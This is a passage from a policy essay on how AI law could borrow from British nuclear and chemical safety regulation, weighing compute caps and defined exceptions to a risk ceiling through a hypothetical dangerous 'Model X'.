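A cap on computing power avoids the last problem, but on its own it would allow any model below the cap, whatever its abilities. For example, a cap of 10²⁷ calculations would allow Model X if the developer trained it with 4 × 10²⁶. A cap therefore works better as a backup to tests of ability than as a replacement for them.

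### A ceiling with a stated exception

The British framework allows exceptions to its risk ceiling for "exceptional reasons" but doesn't define them. A law on AI could keep the ceiling and define the exceptions, and what happened to Model X would depend on their wording.

ONR's exception for a site that would be no safer if it shut down would not apply while the developer has the only copy of the model, because locking that copy away would remove the danger. The exception would matter if the model had already leaked, because banning the developer's version would not remove the stolen copies, and security researchers might need that version to prepare defences.

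An exception for competition would allow the release of Model X as soon as a rival released something equally dangerous. The total risk would then be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the ceiling, and a third company could rely on the same exception. British inspectors take a much narrower view of when an operator may relax its controls. A rival's carelessness does not fit either of the examples HSE gives, which are a large fall in the number of people at risk and new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people had thought.

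An exception for emergencies is easier to defend. Suppose a pandemic has already begun and Model X could bring a vaccine forward by a month, saving 5,000 lives. A minister allows 50 named researchers to use it for six months on computers with no internet connection. If this adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a second pandemic that would kill a million people, the expected toll is ten deaths. The exception reduces the total danger, as emptying the Sellafield silo does, and it ends on a fixed date. The law would also have to specify who may grant the exception, and the developer should be able to apply for it but not decide whether it is granted.
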